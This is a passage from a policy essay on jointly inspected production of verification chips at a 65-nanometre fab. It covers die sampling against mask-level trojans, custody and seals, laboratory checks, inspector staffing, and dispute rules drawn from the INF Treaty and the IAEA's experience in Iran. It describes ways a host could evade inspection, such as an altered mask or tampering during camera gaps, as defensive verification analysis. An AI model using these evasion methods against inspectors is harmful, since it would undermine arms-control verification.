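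A host could defeat this plan by printing one wafer with a second mask that has one altered position. About 83 good chips would carry the change, and the 30 sampled dies would have a 1 in 24 chance of including one. To be certain of including one, inspectors would need a die from each mask position on every wafer, or 720 dies. A random sample would need about 2,130 dies to reduce the chance of missing the change to 5 per cent.

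The smaller sample is justified only if inspectors kept custody of the masks and wafers. If they watched the same masks being used for every wafer and have no gap in their records, they have good reason to think that the die at a given position looks the same on all 24 wafers, and 30 dies can represent the lot. If a camera failed while one wafer was being printed, they could take all 30 positions from that wafer instead of rejecting it. Sampling by position does not protect against someone who alters or swaps single dies after the wafers are cut. For that protection, the parties have to rely on the closed room where they cut and test the wafers.

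Inspectors also need to know where each die came from. Many chips store their wafer number and position in fuses, but the host could write false values. Choosing the dies right after sawing is safer because they are still stuck in their original places on a sheet of adhesive film.

Some of the samples can be rejected dies. The fab prints them with the same masks as the dies that pass, so they contain any change made through a mask, and it would have shredded them anyway. A few finished, packaged chips should also go to the laboratory, because testing rejected dies can't detect a swap during packaging.

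### Choosing and examining the samples

The inspecting party should choose the samples, and only after the lot is complete and under joint seal. If the host learned the choice earlier, it could make sure those dies were genuine. The agreement can set the number of samples in advance, so the host knows how many chips it will lose.

The inspecting party would have the most confidence in a laboratory in its own country. There it could take as long as it liked, use any method and keep that method secret, so the host would not know which changes would go undetected. But the host would lose control of the images and could not check a claim that the laboratory had found a trojan. A laboratory at the plant, like the one at Rokkasho, would keep the images on site and let both sides watch the work. But its instruments would be on the host's territory, and the inspectors would have to guard them.

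It seems best to examine most samples at the plant and send a few to the inspecting party's laboratory. The host could not tell beforehand which dies would be sent, so it would gain little by tampering with the instruments at the plant.

Two laboratories cannot split a die and analyse the same sample, as they can with a plutonium solution. The closest substitute is a twin, meaning a die from the same wafer and the same position in the next block. The parties could seal and keep one or two twins of each sampled die. If one side reports a change made through a mask, the other can look for it in a twin. A change made to a single die would not appear in its twins, so both sides should watch the microscope and sign each image as it is taken.

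A technician who wanted to hide a change could also smear dirt over it, and the examiners might dismiss the gap in the images as bad luck. Any area they can't see should therefore count as unexamined until they have photographed the same area on a twin chip.

The parties also need evidence that their laboratory can find changes, and published claims are a weak guide. Karadağ and colleagues checked the 30 sets of software, images or other material released with the 187 papers, and could reproduce the main results for only seven.

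The inspecting party could easily test the examiners with the method Puschner and colleagues used. Before each examination, it would secretly alter a few cells in the copy of the layout that goes to the examiners. If they fail to report those differences, nobody should rely on their finding that the rest of the chip is clean. Some of the changes should be hard to detect, such as swaps between cells that look alike, or the test will overstate the laboratory's ability. The real reference design would stay sealed so nobody could confuse the two copies.

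### What the images reveal about the process

The laboratory usually prepares a chip by cutting it in half, which can reveal a lot about how the fab builds its chips because it shows the material and thickness of every layer. The host's staff could make this cut instead, then give the laboratory a procedure for stripping the layers. Inspectors would watch the stripping but not see the cross-section.

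Dorschel and colleagues' method needs only the positions of the contacts, so it could also reduce how much the images reveal. It treats two contacts as matching if they are closer than half the smallest spacing in the process. A sealed computer, like the one proposed for comparing layers during production, could extract these positions and then delete the pictures. It would need to keep the pictures of any mismatch. Checking the wiring would require more than contact positions.

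The fab also has less to lose when inspectors image chips it already sells, because anyone who buys one can take it apart. A foreign government with a good laboratory has probably done so with many products from a 65-nanometre plant, so it would learn much less from images of finished chips than from months inside the fab. Unfinished wafers are more sensitive because customers never receive them, so the fab has good reason to insist that they stay in the laboratory at the plant.

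## Running one production lot under joint supervision

The example lot of 25 wafers would keep inspectors at the plant for about 20 weeks. Most of that is cycle time, which *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines as the time from a lot's release into the plant to its last step, including waiting and transport. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 average of about 12 weeks from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The average is not specific to 65 nanometres, but older processes have fewer layers than advanced ones, so 12 weeks is a reasonable planning figure. According to *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, wafer fabrication takes more than 75 per cent of a chip's total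 production time. If fabrication takes 12 weeks, that leaves less than four weeks for testing, sawing and packaging.

The laboratory would need longer. At the speed of the published microscope scans, ten microscopes would take about 47 days to scan just the layer of cells in the 36 dies sampled from the lot. Doing the same for all thirty lots would take nearly four years.

Shrinking the die to 2 square millimetres would solve most of this problem. Ten microscopes could then photograph the cell layer of every sample in about four months. About 35,000 dies would fit on a wafer, so two million chips would take about three lots instead of thirty. Smaller dies are easier to steal and harder to count, but the closed room where the fab cuts and tests the wafers already exists to deal with that.

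### The sequence

An escort from the host is present at every step.

| Step | Who else is there | What both sides sign | What stops the lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and equipment list, before production | Engineers from both sides | Hashes of the layout, cells and mask data; list of permitted machines and instruments | An item that one side has not approved |
| Baseline survey, before production | Inspectors, the fab's area managers | Floor plan, machine list, camera test | An undeclared machine that can print without a mask |
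| Mask sealing, before production | Two inspectors, mask shop staff | Mask numbers, measurements, seal numbers | A mask that does not match its data |
| Start, week 1 | One inspector, the shift supervisor | The numbers of the 25 wafers | A wafer that is not on the list |
| Processing, weeks 1–12 | Inspectors at their posts, machine operators | Each mask loading; a daily note on whether the carrier's record is complete | Printing that no inspector watched |
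| Testing, keys and sawing, week 13 | Two inspectors, test engineers | Dies passed, rejected and shredded; the public keys | Books that do not balance, or a test connection left open |
| Sampling and packaging, weeks 14–20 | Inspectors, analysts from both sides | Position and images of each sampled die | A difference from the reference design |
| Sealed release, week 20 | The inspectors' commander, the plant manager | The certificate, key list and seal numbers | A missing signature |

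The equipment list should require a joint trial of each instrument, to avoid a dispute like the one over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk in March 1990.

In the baseline survey, inspectors would walk the line, look inside each permitted machine, and record every door and loading point so that they could identify later changes. They should also test their system by having the host secretly remove a wafer from a practice carrier, to see whether the cameras detect the removal.

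Under the inspection protocol in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, inspectors had to follow a site's safety rules, including those protecting "controlled environments", and the host provided protective clothing where necessary. This arrangement would suit a clean room. If the fab issues the suits and both sides check them at the door, it is harder for anyone to bring in a camera or carry out a die.

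*Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) notes that masks carry barcodes and identification numbers, and that the mask shop is typically outside the fab. The first seals therefore go on at the shop, and two inspectors travel with the 30 cases. Anyone can copy a barcode, so inspectors measure the masks again at the fab.

Inspectors pick the lot's 25 blank wafers from several hundred in the fab's ordinary stock, so the host can't prepare particular ones. They also choose which wafer the fab sacrifices for process checks. If the laboratory gets the pieces, that wafer can also serve as the inspectors' mid-production sample.

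The INF protocol barred inspectors from interfering directly with work at a site, and inspectors at a fab shouldn't be able to switch off a machine either. Stopping the lot would mean locking its carrier in a cabinet with two locks while the machines keep working for other customers. Some steps must follow each other within hours to keep the wafer's surface from deteriorating, so the parties should agree beforehand where the lot can safely wait. If a problem arises between two such steps, the wafers would continue under watch to the next safe point.

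The certificate should be as factual as the monthly reports from Votkinsk. It would list the chips by public key, describe any gaps in the record, and give the number of dies examined and the differences found. It should not include a claim that the chips contain no trojan, because the inspectors can't know that.

### Thirty inspectors and five posts

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 14 shifts of 12 hours. Four people could cover it by working 42 hours a week each, but only if nobody fell ill or took leave, so five is more realistic. The INF Treaty limited the team to 30 people. A team of that size could include a commander, a deputy, two interpreters and a nurse, leaving 25 people to staff five posts.

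Four of the five posts are fixed: the mask store, the printing area, the closed room for testing and sawing, and a camera desk. The fifth is a mobile inspector who goes wherever something has happened. With thirty lots in the plant, carriers would make about 180 machine visits a day, or one every eight minutes. Software can check that each visit's record is complete, but when a record is incomplete, someone has to reach the machine while the wafers are still there. Without a mobile inspector, that person would have to leave the masks or the printing machine unwatched.

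None of the five posts is at the plant's gate, where an inspector would see mostly other customers' goods.

One inspector per post is light staffing, because an inspector working alone is easier to bribe, threaten or falsely accuse. The INF protocol let a team split only into groups of at least two. Pairs at all five posts would take 50 people, plus the five support staff.

A single lot leaves enough spare staff to post inspectors in pairs where pairs matter most. The closed room is empty for the first 12 weeks, so its staff can provide a second inspector at the mask store. When printing ends, both sides seal the masks, and the people from the mask store and printing area move to the closed room and the laboratory. If lots overlap, the laboratory needs a sixth post and five more people. The laboratory's analysts and the process experts waiting outside the clean room would also be on top of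 the thirty.

The commander should stay for the whole lot. According to the inspection agency's history (Federation of American Scientists copy), the first two commanders at Votkinsk relieved each other every three to four weeks for 16 months. This rotation was manageable when each missile took a few hours to inspect, but at a fab it would mean about five handovers before anyone signed the lot's certificate.

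### Broken seals, failed cameras, repairs and unexpected circuits

If an inspector finds a cracked seal on a mask's case when she goes to fetch it, she leaves the case closed and calls the mobile inspector, and both sides photograph the seal. They measure the mask against its data. If it matches, they put on a new seal, record the incident and continue, probably a day late. Earlier wafers are unaffected as long as an inspector watched the mask every time the fab used it. If the mask doesn't match, both sides seal it as evidence and hold every wafer printed with it since its last good measurement.

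A camera failure is less serious if someone responds quickly. The lot makes about 500 machine visits in 12 weeks, or one every four hours on average, so a two-hour failure at one door will usually affect one visit at most. The mobile inspector finds the carrier, reads the wafer numbers and stays until the camera works again. If the carrier was in a sealed cabinet the whole time, the record has no gap. If it was at a machine, inspectors take extra samples from those wafers or set them aside. They should also count the failures at each door, because a host could arrange five short failures more easily than one long one.

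Repairs will probably be more common than either. The machine's maker may send an engineer in the middle of the night, and neither side has much reason to trust him. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* describes a production machine as a set of processing chambers, chambers for loading and unloading, and robots that move wafers between them. A spare wafer could be in a loading chamber, on a robot or in an idle processing chamber, so inspectors should check those places, and the host can cover the rest of the machine.

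If the machine breaks down with wafers from the lot inside, an inspector watches the engineer take them out and reads their numbers. After the repair, the fab runs 25 numbered test wafers through the machine, and the same 25 should come out.

The most serious case is a die with a connection that is not in the reference design. The analysts first clean the spot and photograph it again. If the connection is still there, they examine the die's twin. If the twin has it too, both sides measure the mask and hold every lot printed with it. If the twin is normal, the cause could be an ordinary defect or an alteration to one die, so the analysts take more dies from that wafer. Both sides can sign the images without agreeing on the cause. The inspectors don't have to prove that anyone acted deliberately before they reject the lot.

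### Ambiguities and violations

An ambiguity is something the inspectors can't explain from what they have seen. A violation is a breach of the agreement, such as printing with an unlisted mask. The cracked seal and the failed camera are ambiguities until somebody finds out more. The Americans at Votkinsk also used the word "ambiguity" for the missiles that left without an X-ray.

When an ambiguity arises, inspectors and plant staff should record the facts together within hours. The commander and the plant manager could then have two days to choose a remedy from an agreed list, such as measuring a mask again or discarding a wafer. If they can't agree, they refer the question to a joint commission of the two governments. Only the governments should decide that the other side has committed a violation, because that is a political judgment.

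The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met whenever either side asked. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, each country sent a representative, a deputy and whatever experts it needed. The two representatives took turns chairing meetings and could set up working groups. The discussions were confidential, but documents recording the results were confidential only if both sides wanted them to be.

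The commission first met five days after the treaty took effect. It provisionally applied inspection procedures that technical teams had worked out that spring, so more than 200 inspections could go ahead while diplomats negotiated the permanent rules. A fab agreement would also need a way to start under provisional procedures, because nobody will anticipate every problem before the first lot.

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had no outside judge and no way to break a tie. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting about Russia's disputed cruise missile, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the November session made no progress. *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian 2016) notes that the commission had not met since 2003. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, the United States reportedly gave the missile's serial number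 and the date and place of its launch at another session in December 2017. Russia replied that the treaty permitted the tests.

Even a body that can vote may not get inspectors back in. By September 2026 the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Jornal do Comércio, *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções*, 2026), but the agency's head did not expect inspectors to regain access soon.

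A fab agreement needs a rule for what happens to the chips if the governments never agree. The simplest rule is to keep each lot sealed until both sides sign for it, and to destroy it with both sides watching if either signature is still missing after perhaps 90 days. The inspecting party could abuse this rule by rejecting good lots to keep the host short of chips, so it should pay for any lot it rejects without evidence of a difference or a gap in the record.

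### Lost monitoring in Iran

The IAEA's monitoring of Iran's centrifuge workshops resembles a fab inspection more closely than the inspections at Votkinsk do, because the agency was watching machines that made components. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it continuously monitored the equipment and places that produced rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts, according to a 2025 IAEA report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

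Iran stopped implementing the deal on 23 February 2021, nearly three years after the United States announced its withdrawal. According to the IAEA's report of 9 June 2022, the cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The agency would receive them only if Iran returned to the deal.

In June 2021, apparent sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the four cameras, and Iran removed them all, Euronews (2021) reported. Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), a second camera was severely damaged, and the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

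Iran agreed on 12 September 2021 that inspectors could service the monitoring equipment, but turned them away from the Karaj workshop two weeks later. The IAEA's report of 26 September says that inspectors could neither install new cameras nor confirm that production had not resumed. They installed the cameras that December. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, hoped the cameras would help "put the story back together". Six months later, the agency was still not certain that the workshop had produced nothing during the gap in monitoring.

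Inspectors needed both working cameras and access to the recordings. They installed cameras at a new workshop in Esfahan on 24 January 2022, but the IAEA reported on 6 April that it could not confirm whether production there had begun.

Seals worked better in this case. Inspectors sealed the production machines at Karaj on 22 January before removing the cameras. Iran later moved the machines to Natanz, where inspectors found the seals in place on 4 April and concluded that the machines were not operating. According to the IAEA's report of 14 April, inspectors installed cameras on 12 April and only then removed the seals, and Iran told them the next day that the machines would start. A fab should likewise have cameras installed before seals are removed when a stopped lot goes back into production, and a data centre should do the same when it opens a sealed box of chips.

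In June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove the 27 cameras it had installed under the deal. About 40 others, covered by a separate agreement, stayed, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within "three to four weeks", but it wasn't. By September 2025 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, "which it will not be possible to restore".

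Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog’s blind spots* reports that in 2024 inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant watched trucks deliver advanced centrifuges without knowing where the machines had come from. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew all its inspectors. According to Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي*, Iran has barred them from its nuclear facilities since that month.

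A gap of three to four weeks in a 12-week lot would cover 125 to 165 machine visits. The Iranian case is also a strong argument against keeping the only copy of the recordings on the host's territory. Since the fab's footage would need two keys to view, the parties could send an encrypted copy to a third country every day. The host would still control its key but could no longer destroy the evidence.

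### What remains after an expulsion

If the host expels the inspectors, their certificates for chips already released still describe how the fab made those chips, and the inspecting party can still cut open any that it holds. For chips in the host's data centres, a valid signature shows that a reading came from a listed key, but without inspections nobody can tell whether the host has tampered with the device since it arrived.

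Finished chips in a sealed store are like the machines that Iran moved to Natanz. Inspectors can't vouch for the chips while away, but may be able to when they return if the seals are intact and the count is right. A half-finished lot is probably lost, because the wafers would either spoil in storage or go through steps that no inspector watched. Inspectors would have to measure every mask before it was used again.

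Either side could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice if it named the extraordinary events it thought had put its supreme interests at risk. A similar rule would give a 20-week lot time to finish, as long as the inspectors kept their rights during the notice period and the fab started no new lots under the agreement. The host could also reject inspectors one at a time, so production should pause automatically if fewer than 20 people are available for the posts.

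### One plant or two

The parties could use one plant, with the rival's inspectors living beside it, or one plant in each country. A single plant needs only one team of 30, one set of masks and one laboratory. But the host can expel the inspectors without having its own expelled in return. The host may also come to see the arrangement as unfair, as Moscow did with the monitoring at Votkinsk after the Russian inspectors left Utah.

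Two plants would need 60 inspectors and two laboratories even if each plant made half the chips, because the number of posts at a plant doesn't depend on how many lots it runs. The parties would also have to approve two layouts, since standard cells differ between fabs. But a second plant would give each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors could lose their access if it didn't.

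A data centre could also install one chip from each plant and compare their readings. Someone would then have to corrupt both chips to forge a reading unnoticed. But either chip might leak data, so a state that fears theft would want a chip from its own plant to control all data leaving the building.

A second plant makes expulsion less likely but wouldn't much reduce the damage if it happened. The country whose inspectors were expelled would probably expel the other's in return, and neither would then trust new chips from the other's plant. A second plant is therefore worth the expense mainly if the data centres will need new verification chips for many years.

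One plant should be enough for a single order. With the smaller die, three lots would supply two million chips and a fourth would provide several hundred thousand spares. The parties could finish all four lots within about a year, before any data centre installed a chip, and the inspectors could then leave.
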